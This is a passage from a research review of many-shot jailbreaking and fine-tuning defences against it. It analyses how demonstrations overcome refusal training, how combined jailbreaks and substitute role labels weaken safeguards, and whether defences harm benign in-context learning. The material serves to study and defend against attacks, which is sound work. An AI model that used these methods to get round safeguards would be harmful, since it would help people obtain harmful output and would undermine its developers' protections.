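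*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the decline to a "squeezing effect". When training pushes down an answer that is already improbable, it also takes probability away from most other answers and concentrates it on the few that were already most likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both preferred and rejected answers became much less probable on test data too.

Developers can avoid some of this. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), plain DPO drove the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers towards zero, while a version with a supervised term did not. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a similar term, which kept the preferred answers almost unchanged, but still found losses on tasks outside the training target. In *Fixing It in Post* (2025), however, applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning improved Llama 3.1 8B's scores on truthfulness, reasoning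 and following instructions.

### How far the analogy with benign learning holds

The fall in the favoured language after DPO is better evidence that training can damage a model's knowledge of the preferred behaviour than that it damages benign in-context learning, as developers fear. Every language in the experiment was either favoured or suppressed, while a bank's filing codes or a novelist's dialogue would be neither. A closer analogue would include a sixth language that fine-tuning neither rewarded nor punished. Pretraining had also covered all five languages, so the models only had to infer from the prompt which one to use, whereas a model would have to learn the bank's codes from the prompt itself.

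Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested benign learning more directly by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. In some tasks, the model had to learn something from the examples that it couldn't otherwise know, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons on these tasks and raised it in 7. In other tasks, the examples mainly helped the model use abilities it already had, and instruction tuning lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8.

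This pattern may explain why other tests show no loss from fine-tuning. Upasani and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sorted bank customers' requests far better than the base model, which was close to guessing with one to five demonstrations per class. A capable model can often work out how to sort requests from general knowledge, but it can learn one person's opinions only from the prompt.

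The losses that Sorensen and colleagues measured can't be attributed to refusal training alone, because instruction tuning also teaches many other things. Their prompts were also short, at no more than 1,024 tokens. One cause they suggest is that instruction tuning gives models strong priors that are hard to override with examples. If so, the change that makes harmful behaviour harder to start could also make a user's unusual preferences harder to learn. They avoided most of the loss by training base models on sequences of examples from many tasks and people. On new tasks, the resulting models usually learned from examples at least as well as the base models.

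### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues compared the scaling laws on seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and no law clearly fit best. The fits varied greatly by task. On personality questions, the Bayesian law's typical error was below 2.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. On prompts built from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the error ranged from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 121% for Gemma 2B.

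Arora and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has had no instruction tuning. Instruction tuning lowered the prior of harmful compliance and of three malign personality traits. But as demonstrations accumulated, the fitted probability of the harmful task rose until it levelled off in both models. They conclude that instruction tuning changes the prior but not the model's knowledge of each task.

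The other fitted values complicate this conclusion:

| Task | E, Base | E, Instruct | P₊, Base | P₊, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| CREAK (judging claims) | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
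| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The personality rows give two values for P₊ because each fit covers both the trait and its opposite.

Instruction tuning changed more than the prior, since a change in the prior alone would leave each pair of columns equal. P₊ for HarmBench requests fell by more than half. Taken literally, this means that no number of demonstrations would make Instruct give the demonstrated answer more than 39% of the time. On the personality questions, P₊ rose to nearly 1, so with enough demonstrations Instruct would imitate a malign character more consistently than Base. The changes in E are harder to interpret, because the evidence in each demonstration also depends on P₋, the probability of the same answer under the alternative task.

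The HarmBench values are the least reliable in the table because the law fits those curves badly and the prompts held no more than about 8,000 tokens. Arora and colleagues also measured only the probability of a short phrase that opened every demonstrated answer, so the fit would miss compliance that began with different words. Their data give good support for the claim that instruction tuning lowered the prior and that demonstrations overcame this, but much weaker support for the claim that nothing else changed.

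### Whether fine-tuning removes abilities or hides them

Later work on the same personality questions also found that demonstrations bring back suppressed behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of five attitudes that developers train models to avoid, and all five returned. Their Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's behaviour on held-out data. They could also make an attitude return after fewer or more demonstrations by adding a fixed vector to Llama's internal activations, which had the same effect as changing its prior. But they chose these attitudes partly because models pick them up quickly, so the result doesn't show how often suppressed behaviour returns in general.

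In some experiments, a few examples or instructions failed to recover an ability that further training then restored. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applied unlearning, or training meant to erase particular knowledge, to a model called Yi-6B. The model's score on the erased material fell from 78.90 to zero. Five demonstrations raised it only to 0.01, but further fine-tuning brought it back to 78.21. This shows that an ability can survive in the weights when demonstrations fail to revive it, although many-shot jailbreaking uses hundreds of demonstrations rather than five.

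Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found something similar with instructions in place of demonstrations. They trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models gradually lost the ability to answer from the other side when told to, and in most of these failures they also couldn't identify which answer the other side would give. Briefly training Llama 3.1 to identify those answers raised both abilities from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the model largely kept its trained default. A developer may therefore be able to keep a strong default and restore flexibility separately.

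*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a stricter test for removal: restoring an ability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Yi-6B and the models of Dierking and colleagues fall well short. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data may come closer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on filtered data, that resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats. Filtering could lower P₊ for requests that need specialist knowledge, but it would do little against insults or malign yes-or-no answers, which don't need such knowledge.

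Removing knowledge can also damage benign use of the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) applied six unlearning methods to two small models and then supplied the erased facts in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at answering questions from the supplied text, and some reduced performance to almost nothing. Peng and colleagues then added a training term that kept the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt contained the facts. Across three of the methods, this raised average scores from 0.54 to 0.98 on one model and from 0.62 to 0.97 on the other, while the models' ability to answer without the facts in the prompt changed by only two or three percentage points. Most of the damage in this test therefore came from a training objective that did nothing to preserve use of the prompt, and could be avoided with little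 effect on forgetting. The test involved reading supplied facts, which is easier than learning a task from demonstrations.

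## The first fine-tuning experiments: harder to start, no slower to learn

Comparing Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning doesn't show how the model changes during tuning. Anil and colleagues could track those changes because Anthropic trains its own models, and they could also include the attack in the training data. The debate over whether fine-tuning can stop many-shot jailbreaking starts with their 2024 experiments. In every run, training raised the intercept of the harmful curve and left its slope roughly unchanged.

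### Ordinary safety training

Anthropic trained its assistants in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a separate preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At several points in each stage, Anil and colleagues measured the NLL of harmful answers after different numbers of demonstrations. They used the insult questions in both stages and added requests for help with deception in the reinforcement learning stage.

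The later curves were higher but no flatter. A harmful answer became less probable at the start, but adding demonstrations raised its probability as quickly as before. If more of the same training could solve the problem, the curves should have flattened.

The intercept rose sharply during reinforcement learning, which tends to make a model more certain of its preferred wording. This certainty lowers the probability of any other wording, so the NLL of a harmful answer can rise without the model becoming any safer. Raising a setting called temperature can partly reverse this by spreading probability more evenly over the possible next words. To check whether greater certainty explained the rise, Anil and colleagues tried six temperatures on Claude 2.0. The best one lowered the insult curve only slightly compared with the rise during reinforcement learning, so greater certainty was probably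 not the main cause.

The NLL values in these experiments run into the hundreds because Anil and colleagues summed the NLL of every token in an answer. Most of that total reflects the answer's exact wording, and very little reflects the decision to comply. Suppose the wording of a harmful answer accounts for 240 nats even in a model that is certain to comply. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of complying, that adds 13.8 nats, for a total of 253.8. If demonstrations then raise the chance to one half, the total falls to 240.7. The total drops by only about 5%, even though the model has gone from almost never complying to complying half the time.

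A shallow slope can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour. The fine-tuning results include only NLL curves, not success rates for the trained models. However, Anil and colleagues wrote in a plain-language summary that fine-tuning a model to refuse such attacks "merely delayed the jailbreak" and that harmful outputs eventually appeared.

A far simpler model failed similarly. *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning Through Finetuning and Alignment* (2024) fine-tuned a small transformer that predicts points on a curve never to output a value above a set limit. The more examples above that limit the prompt contained, the more often the model exceeded it too. This shows that contrary examples can override a fine-tuned constraint even when nothing in the task is harmful, though the experiment didn't separate the intercept from the slope.

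### Supervised training on the attack

Anil and colleagues next trained a model directly on the attack, using prompts with one to ten demonstrations and training it to answer the final question well every time. The demonstration questions, the demonstration answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, which makes eight types of prompt. Four types showed harmful answers, and the other four showed only good ones, to encourage good answers after benign demonstrations too. They said they wanted the model to resist the attack while keeping its capacity to handle long prompts.

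The good answers came from data Anthropic had collected to train preference models, and a model without refusal training wrote the harmful ones. The paper gives the amount of training only in tokens, up to about 1.07 billion.

For testing, Anil and colleagues used up to 30 demonstrations, three times the maximum in training. They measured four combinations, and in each the measured answer was of the same kind as the demonstrated ones:

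| Questions | Answers, demonstrated and measured | Effect of supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Intercept rose, slope did not fall |
| Harmless | Harmful | Intercept rose, slope did not fall |
| Harmless | Good | Slope fell towards zero |
| Harmful | Safe | Slope fell towards zero |

The slope on harmful answers didn't fall even though half the prompt types trained the model to disregard harmful demonstrations, possibly because the training prompts were too short for the slope to have much effect on the loss. In the earlier worked example, the prior odds of the harmful mode were one in a million and each demonstration added 0.1 nats of evidence. After ten demonstrations the odds are still only about 1 in 368,000, so the model already gives the good answer almost every time. Learning more slowly from harmful demonstrations would reduce its training loss by less than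 three millionths of a nat, so there would be almost no training pressure to change the slope. Yet an attacker with 138 demonstrations would still reach even odds.

Anil and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One test would be to train on prompts long enough to jailbreak the model, because lowering the intercept for safe answers would then no longer be enough to fit the data. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* later flattened the harmful slope with longer training prompts and other changes.

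Anil and colleagues published no error bars, arguing that trends across several datasets were more informative than precise numbers on one. A large drop in the slope would probably have been visible in their plots, but a small one might not have been. The data, code and models are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments exactly.

### Reinforcement learning on the attack

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only correct answers, while reinforcement learning can also penalise the mistakes the model makes when it falls for an attack. Reinforcement learning therefore had a reasonable chance of succeeding where supervised fine-tuning had failed. In the original version of the paper, Anil and colleagues report using a snapshot of Claude Instant, a smaller Anthropic model, taken before reinforcement learning. In the later conference version, they describe the model as a smaller instance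 of Claude 2.0.

The researchers started from Anthropic's usual mixture of general conversations and replaced the part meant to teach harmlessness with many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations. Some prompts contained harmful answers and others contained good ones. The attack could still work on a model at this stage, so the preference model would have harmful answers to penalise.

Over 200 training steps, the intercept on harmful answers rose and the slope again stayed about the same. Anil and colleagues also raised the attack prompts' share of the mixture to as much as half and saw no qualitative difference, so the failure probably wasn't due to too few attack prompts. But adding more ten-demonstration prompts doesn't train the model on longer ones. Once the model stops giving harmful answers to ten-demonstration prompts, the preference model has none left to penalise, however many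 of these prompts the mixture contains.

### The benign curves went flat

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to benign learning. Before supervised training, demonstrations of good answers made further good answers more probable, but afterwards they had almost no effect. Training therefore nearly eliminated benign in-context learning without slowing the harmful kind, which is the opposite of what a developer wants.

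The model may have lost some of its ability to learn from benign examples, or it may have already learned to give those answers during training and so had nothing more to learn from the demonstrations. Anil and colleagues favour the second explanation, writing that the network "learns the distribution of benign answers".

The scaling law of Arora and colleagues shows how both could produce a flat curve. Suppose a good answer has a probability of 0.5 if the model is certain that it should answer in the demonstrated way, and 0.05 otherwise. A model that begins with even odds between the two gives the answer a probability of 0.275, or an NLL of 1.29. Demonstrations then bring the NLL down to 0.69. Training could flatten this curve in two ways:

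| | NLL with no demonstrations | NLL after many |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| The model already expects to answer this way (prior 0.999) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The model no longer learns from demonstrations (E = 0) | 1.29 | 1.29 |

The height of the flat curve distinguishes the two readings. The curve should be flat at about the level that demonstrations used to reach if the model has nothing left to learn, and should stay near its old starting point if the model has stopped learning.

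On this test, the supervised results fit the second reading better. Anil and colleagues contrast them with the reinforcement learning results, where the benign intercept rose, and describe no such rise under supervised training. Their benign test also used the same kinds of questions and answers as the training data. The questions were unrelated to one another, so an answer about opera couldn't help with a question about guitars. The model could mainly learn the style of the answers from the demonstrations, and it had just practised that style at length.

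The harmful curves are also evidence against a general loss of in-context learning. The trained model still learned from harmful demonstrations about as fast as it did before training, including demonstrations with harmless questions, so any loss must have been selective.

This explanation fits reinforcement learning less well. Anil and colleagues report that the benign slope approached zero there too, but good answers from the test data became less probable than before. They suggest that the model's own way of answering had moved away from the style of the test answers. If so, the model still had that style to learn, yet up to about 30 demonstrations made little difference. The model seems to keep its own style whatever the examples show, which would be a problem for a novelist who wants the next scene in a character's voice. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from one training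 setup and one kind of test data.

### What would settle it

The benign prompts in the training set probably did little to protect the model's ability to learn from examples. In all eight types, the right response was an ordinary good answer to the final question, which a model could give without reading the demonstrations. Nothing in the data resembled the bank's filing codes, where the answer depends on the earlier messages, so a model could have fitted the training set perfectly whether or not it could still learn such codes.

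The most direct test would therefore use tasks that training can't have taught, such as sorting messages into categories labeled with made-up numbers. Researchers would measure how accuracy changes with the number of demonstrations, before and after training on the attack. If the two accuracy curves matched, the flat curves for ordinary good answers would be harmless. If the trained model needed more demonstrations or stopped improving earlier, training would have damaged benign in-context learning.

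Anil and colleagues don't report a general test of this kind. They ran their six benign question sets on the base model behind Claude 2.0, not on the models they had trained to resist the attack. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* later included a task that a model could learn only from its prompt.

Measuring accuracy on made-up codes would not show whether the model had become less flexible in style, so researchers could also supply examples in an unfamiliar but harmless style and check whether the model adopts it. The style would have to be absent from the fine-tuning data. Otherwise, a flat curve could again mean that the model already knew it.

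It would also help to have a control model, a second copy given the same amount of training on ordinary conversations. Sorensen and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning often makes models worse at learning things they can know only from the prompt, so a drop in that ability after training on the attack might come from the extra fine-tuning and not from the attack prompts. Comparing the two copies would help distinguish these causes. Anil and colleagues did track a model through ordinary training, but they reported only its harmful curves.

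### Whether a higher intercept is enough

A deployed model only has to withstand prompts that fit in its context window. If training raises the intercept so far that a successful attack needs more demonstrations than the window can hold, the slope no longer matters for that attack. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a deployed model with a limited window.

If the power law has no floor, the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to C^(1/α), where C sets the intercept and α the slope. Raising the intercept therefore helps most when the slope is shallow. In the supervised experiment, the harmful curves for harmful questions lie between roughly 250 and 310 nats, which suggests an α below 0.1. If α is 0.05, raising C by 10% multiplies the required number of demonstrations by 6.7, so an attack that took 100 would take about 670.

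*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* makes a projection of this kind for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It estimates that, on one set of harmful questions, the attack would begin to work at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens. That is four times the 8,192-token window the paper gives for the model. But Upasani and colleagues gave the same model thousands of demonstrations in their banking test, far more than 8,192 tokens can hold, so the projected attack would fit if the model were deployed with a longer window.

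Anil and colleagues themselves object that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining many-shot jailbreaking with other jailbreaks. A small change in the intercept then helps the attacker as much as it helped the developer. In the example with α at 0.05, a second jailbreak that lowers C by 5% would cut the number of demonstrations needed from about 670 to about 240.

Their experiments give this objection some support. On requests about illegal or regulated goods, adding another known jailbreak made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length they tested. On a separate set of 200 HarmBench requests, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% after 128 ordinary demonstrations and with around 40% when the attack also used other jailbreaks. Adding a different technique, which requires access to the model's weights, had a large effect on short prompts but a much smaller one on long prompts.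 Combining attacks can therefore help an attacker, but how much depends on which attacks are combined.

The objection shows that a developer who measures the margin against the plain attack will overestimate it, though a higher intercept could still be enough. Measuring against known combinations with other jailbreaks would give a better estimate, but it would miss jailbreaks that haven't been discovered yet. If the slope were zero, those jailbreaks could still work on their own, but an attacker couldn't make them stronger by adding demonstrations.

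Anil and colleagues concluded that none of their fine-tuning methods gave lasting protection. In one test, a warning placed around the prompt worked much better. They left open the possibility that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning could succeed, but expected this to be hard without unintended damage to the model.

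## A later experiment that slowed harmful learning, and how it tested for side effects

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, a contributor to the 2024 study, fine-tuned a model on many-shot attacks. They found that this flattened the slope on harmful answers, which Anthropic's training had not done. The trained model could still learn a new task from its prompt, though they tested only one such task.

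### What the training set contained

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Many of these were attacks in which an invented assistant misbehaved repeatedly before giving a proper final reply. The assistant either answered harmful questions (8 to 49 demonstrations) or insulted the user (8 to 65 demonstrations). The final reply was a refusal if the last question was harmful and a polite answer if it was innocent. Training rewarded only this final reply, so the model was not trained to write the harmful ones.

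Half of the attacks used the model's own role labels, the special markers that separate a user's text from the assistant's, and the other half used made-up labels. A company that hosts a model can strip the real labels from user input, a defence called input sanitization, and an attacker then has to use substitutes.

The remaining examples were meant to protect the model's other abilities. Most were ordinary conversations about science and everyday matters. A few were number-sequence tasks that the model could answer correctly only by learning from worked examples in the user's message. The 2024 training data had no prompts that required this kind of learning.

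Ackerman and Panickssery updated every layer of the model at a low learning rate, in one pass through the data. They chose 4,000 examples because performance on held-out data had stopped improving at about that point in pilot runs.

### Effect on the attack

They tested the model with up to 48 demonstrations on three sets of harmful questions and one set of insults. The first harmful set and the insults came from the same sources as the training data, though the test examples were new. The other two harmful sets came from different sources. A negative slope means harmful answers become more likely as the number of demonstrations grows.

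| Question set | Intercept before | Intercept after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful set | 1.07 | 1.25 | −0.056 | −0.029 |
| Second harmful set | 1.48 | 1.43 | −0.032 | +0.036 |
| Third harmful set | 1.54 | 1.43 | −0.036 | +0.006 |
| Insults | 2.10 | 2.26 | −0.057 | +0.003 |

On the two unfamiliar sets, the intercept fell slightly, so the protection there came entirely from the change in slope. Anil and colleagues had instead found a higher intercept and an unchanged slope.

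The positive slopes mean that harmful demonstrations now made harmful answers less likely. A plausible reason is that in training, a run of bad replies always came before a good one, so a longer run became a stronger cue to behave well. The training worked least well on the first harmful set, where the slope only halved and the model still learned from the demonstrations, though more slowly.

Ackerman and Panickssery also had the model write replies to the longest prompts they tested, which held 28 demonstrations for the third harmful set and 48 for the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives both figures where the judges disagreed.

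| Question set | Real labels, before | Real labels, after | Made-up labels, before | Made-up labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful set | 54–56% | 98% | 99% | 97–98% |
| Second harmful set | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Third harmful set | 78–79% | 96% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% | 27–46% | 98–99% |

The untuned model replied appropriately to 98% of the insult questions with no demonstrations and to 3–4% with 48. The slope of −0.057 looks shallow despite this drop, so the share of appropriate replies is more informative.

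On the three harmful sets, input sanitization, which forces the attacker to use made-up labels, worked about as well as fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this is partly because a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B struggles to interpret unfamiliar labels. If so, sanitization would be less effective for larger models. It also does nothing to stop an attacker who downloads the weights and runs the model privately, whereas the effects of fine-tuning remain in the weights unless someone trains them away.

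The protection extended to prompts shorter than any attack in the training set. After four insulting demonstrations, the fine-tuned model replied appropriately 98% of the time, compared with 58% for the untuned model. On the third harmful set, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the untuned model after four demonstrations (92–93% against 97%), but the difference could have been due to chance.

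### Tests of refusal and conversation

Ackerman and Panickssery measured over-refusal with 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a public set of dangerous requests that models should refuse and harmless ones that only look dangerous. After fine-tuning, the model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and slightly more of the dangerous ones, though the second change was not significant.

This is evidence against the idea that training on attacks makes a model overcautious in general. But each OR-Bench prompt is a single request, so the test can't detect a model that answers one question about drug doses but refuses to mark a nursing student's whole exam.

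Scores on MT-Bench, which grades answers to open-ended questions over two turns of conversation, changed little, from an average of 7.85 for the untuned model to 7.73 for the fine-tuned model (p = 0.60). The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on the first turn (8.34 against 8.25) but lower on the second (7.12 against 7.45), where a model has to take account of what came before. The 95% confidence interval for the second-turn change ran from a loss of 0.94 to a gain of 0.28, which rules out a very large loss but not a moderate one.

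Longer conversations gave less reassuring results. Ackerman and Panickssery showed the judges a reply from each model and asked which was more appropriate. They repeated every comparison with the order reversed.

| Earlier conversation | Judge | Preferred fine-tuned | Preferred untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all refused (first set) | Claude | 48% | 36% |
| | GPT-4 | 52% | 29% |
| Harmful requests, all refused (second set) | Claude | 67% | 15% |
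| | GPT-4 | 70% | 11% |
| Unrelated harmless questions | Claude | 23% | 52% |
| | GPT-4 | 20% | 59% |
| Real chats from Chatbot Arena | Claude | 22% | 53% |
| | GPT-4 | 18% | 53% |

The results in every row but the first are statistically significant. The judges liked the fine-tuned model's refusals, which addressed the particular request, whereas the untuned model gave a stock sentence. In harmless conversations, however, they preferred the untuned model by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery read the replies and noticed that the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

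When the judges rated replies one at a time, the gap shrank. On the Arena chats, Claude approved 88% of the fine-tuned model's replies and 93% of the untuned model's, and GPT-4 approved 69% and 78%. Neither difference is statistically significant, and Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the two models are equally likely to respond appropriately. But the confidence intervals include drops of up to 13 points with one judge and 21 with the other, so a safer conclusion is that the test was too small to show whether the models differ.

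Because of how the question was worded, a needless refusal could pass the one-at-a-time test. The judges had to say whether a reply went against typical safety training, and were told to disregard whether it was thorough or clever.

It is unclear whether the change in style reflects weaker in-context learning. The proper replies in the training set came from existing datasets, not from Llama, so the model may just have picked up their style. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more, and more varied, ordinary conversations would fix the problem. Alternatively, the model may have become less responsive to earlier turns, which would be a real loss. Measuring how closely each model matched the style of the earlier replies would distinguish these explanations, which a judge's preference doesn't.

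### What the parity task can and can't detect

The main evidence that benign in-context learning survived comes from a parity task. Each demonstration was a string of 16 ones and zeros followed by 16 words, each "even" or "odd". The words indicated whether the number of ones so far was even or odd, so 1 0 1 1 would give odd, odd, even, odd. The prompt never explained the rule. With 1 to 64 demonstrations, the fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the untuned one.

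This is better evidence than anything in the 2024 study. A model that guessed each word would get all 16 right once in 65,536 tries, and general knowledge doesn't help much without instructions. Performance also rose with the number of demonstrations, up to a point, so the task measures learning from many examples. If the training had taught the model to ignore its prompt entirely, the parity scores would have dropped.

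The parity task may miss side effects because it closely resembles the data meant to protect in-context learning. Both consist of short strings of symbols that follow a hidden rule, while an attack is a conversation between a user and an assistant. A model could therefore do perfectly in training and on the parity task by learning from examples made of digits and discounting examples made of dialogue. It might then learn the bank's filing codes if staff pasted them in as a list, but not if they pasted them in as a chat log.

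The parity task also doesn't test whether demonstrations can override an existing habit, because nothing in Llama's earlier training gave it a preference for "odd" over "even". If further training made defaults such as politeness or long answers harder to override, the parity score would not change.

The insult prompts give a practical reason for this worry. Their questions were innocent, and only the tone of the demonstrated answers was wrong. In that half of the attack data, the model was in effect learning to keep its own tone when dozens of examples show a different one. A novelist writing a foul-tempered character wants the model to follow the examples instead. The ordinary conversations in the training set would not have corrected for this, because they show the assistant behaving as it normally does.

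Ackerman and Panickssery report slopes only for harmful answers, so it is unknown whether the curves for good answers went flat, as they did in the 2024 experiments.

A stronger test would use harmless demonstrations that go against the model's usual behavior and present them as a conversation, as the attack does. It would include several such tasks, since learning on a single task may happen to be easy to preserve. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) already provides some of the material. It evaluates Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, among other models, so researchers could run the same benchmark before and after fine-tuning.

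### Why the result differs from the 2024 one

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the training attacks that used made-up labels, and write that without them the fine-tuned model does not generalize beyond its training set. This is reasonable, since a model that sees attacks in many formats has to learn what they share instead of learning to distrust a single format. But they give no slopes for a model trained without the made-up labels, so readers can't judge how large the effect was. The explanation also fits the 2024 results imperfectly, because in those the slope did not fall even on the kinds of question and answer that the training had covered.

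The length of the training attacks is a more likely explanation, and it would be simple to test. Anil and colleagues used at most ten demonstrations, which probably put little pressure on the model to change the slope. Llama 3.1 8B already gave insults about four times in ten after four demonstrations, and almost always after 48. Training on 8 to 65 demonstrations therefore covered the lengths at which the attack worked well, which put more pressure on the model to learn less from each demonstration.

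Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect support in *LongSafety*. They fine-tuned six small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on safe answers to prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. When they removed the long text but kept the same questions and answers, and mixed in general long-context training to compensate, safety on long prompts improved less. Short safety examples apparently don't teach a model everything it needs to respond safely to long prompts.

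Model size may also matter. Anthropic's models were probably much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, and larger models learn faster from demonstrations, including harmful ones. Nobody has run the same fine-tuning on small and large models to see whether the slope is harder to change in larger models.

Updating every layer is a weaker explanation, unless Anthropic updated only part of its model. More training can be ruled out, because the later experiment's 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens total no more than 33 million tokens, while the supervised runs of 2024 used up to about 1.07 billion.

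Meta reported using supervised fine-tuning to strengthen Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking before releasing it, according to *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The "untuned" model may therefore have already had a partial defence, which the later fine-tuning may have extended. If so, the same 4,000 examples might achieve less on a model without that earlier training.

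### Attempts to steer the model instead

Before settling on fine-tuning alone, Ackerman and Panickssery tried to block the attack with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs to push it towards a concept. They used the concept of authorship because the model might resist better if it perceived the invented assistant's replies as written by the user rather than as its own past behaviour.

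They tried a vector from their earlier work on whether models recognise their own writing, and two more built by contrasting user text or labels with assistant text or labels. They varied the layer and the strength. Every version was either too weak to affect the attack or disturbed normal in-context processing along with the attack.

The model may have been treating the unfamiliar vectors as noise, so they added the vectors during fine-tuning to let the model adapt to them. They also tried random vectors and vectors learned in training. None reliably beat fine-tuning without vectors. In a last attempt, they first trained the model on what the vectors meant. It learned to identify the words marked as the assistant's perfectly and could do closely related exercises, but this did not improve its refusals under attack.

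These failures are only weak evidence that harmful and benign in-context learning are hard to separate inside a model, because they show only that these particular vectors didn't separate them. The fine-tuned model did at least separate attacks from parity strings, so some change to the weights can make that distinction.

In one variant of fine-tuning, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict some of the invented assistant's bad replies, hoping it would better distinguish that speaker from itself. The slopes became much flatter, and the other tests looked good. But the researchers dropped the method because it involves training a model to produce harmful text, and they judged the risk that the model would learn the behaviour too great.

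### The untested part of the context window

All the attacks fitted into 8,192 tokens, which Ackerman and Panickssery give as the model's context window. That figure is wrong for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a context length of 128K, sixteen times as much, according to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes extending the largest model's window from 8K to 128K in six stages.

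The lower number may have come from a software setting. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, a packaged version of the model, supports up to 128K tokens but uses 8,192 by default. Ackerman and Panickssery don't say where they got their number.

The mistake doesn't affect their measurements, but it does affect how much of the context window the result covers. They projected that the attack would start to work again with a 32,000-token prompt. That prompt fills only a quarter of the real window, so anyone could send it. The projection is rough because it relies on a threshold interpolated between two measurements.

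Ackerman and Panickssery consider whether the slope might turn downward again in longer prompts. They think this is unlikely because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope up to hundreds of demonstrations, and they add that training on longer attacks might solve the problem if it arose. The finding from Anil and colleagues is only partly reassuring because it comes from models that remained vulnerable to the attack. It is weak evidence about whether a model trained to recover on prompts with at most 65 demonstrations would still recover in longer ones.

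Huang and colleagues found that the benefit of their training carried over to prompts longer than those they trained on. But Kim and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.1 at up to 128K tokens, found that context length affected safety more than the content of the demonstrations did, and they doubt that training on harmful examples is enough.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication at 8,192 tokens or more. The *LongSafety* experiments come closest in scale, and they address many-shot jailbreaking among other dangers. Huang and colleagues report no loss on general benchmarks such as LongBench and MMLU, but those benchmarks combine so many skills that the scores would barely change if a model only got worse at learning from demonstrations. Their safety test was also multiple-choice, so it shows that a model can pick out the safe reply, which is easier than giving one under attack.

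## Training a model to answer as if the surrounding text were absent

Ackerman and Panickssery took the proper replies in their training set from existing datasets, which may be why their model's conversational style changed. In consistency training, the model supplies its own replies. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when a user asks directly, but complies when the same request comes inside a role-play story. The direct refusal shows how the model should have answered the story. Developers pair the clean prompt with a version wrapped in misleading text, and train the model to treat the wrapped prompt like the clean one.

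### Matching outputs and matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two forms of the method. In output matching, the original model answers the clean prompt, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give that saved answer to the wrapped prompt:

output loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of y)

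Here y is the saved clean answer, yₜ is its t-th token, and p is the probability that the model being trained assigns. The loss is therefore the negative log-likelihood of y given the wrapped prompt.

Activation matching compares what happens inside the model as it reads the two prompts:

activation loss = average over layers l and positions t of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h is the vector of internal activations at one layer and position in the model being trained, and h₀ is the corresponding vector in the original model, which is kept fixed. Irpan and colleagues compare only the longest run of tokens that ends both prompts, because training on every position made the model unstable. In a many-shot prompt, that run would include the whole final question.

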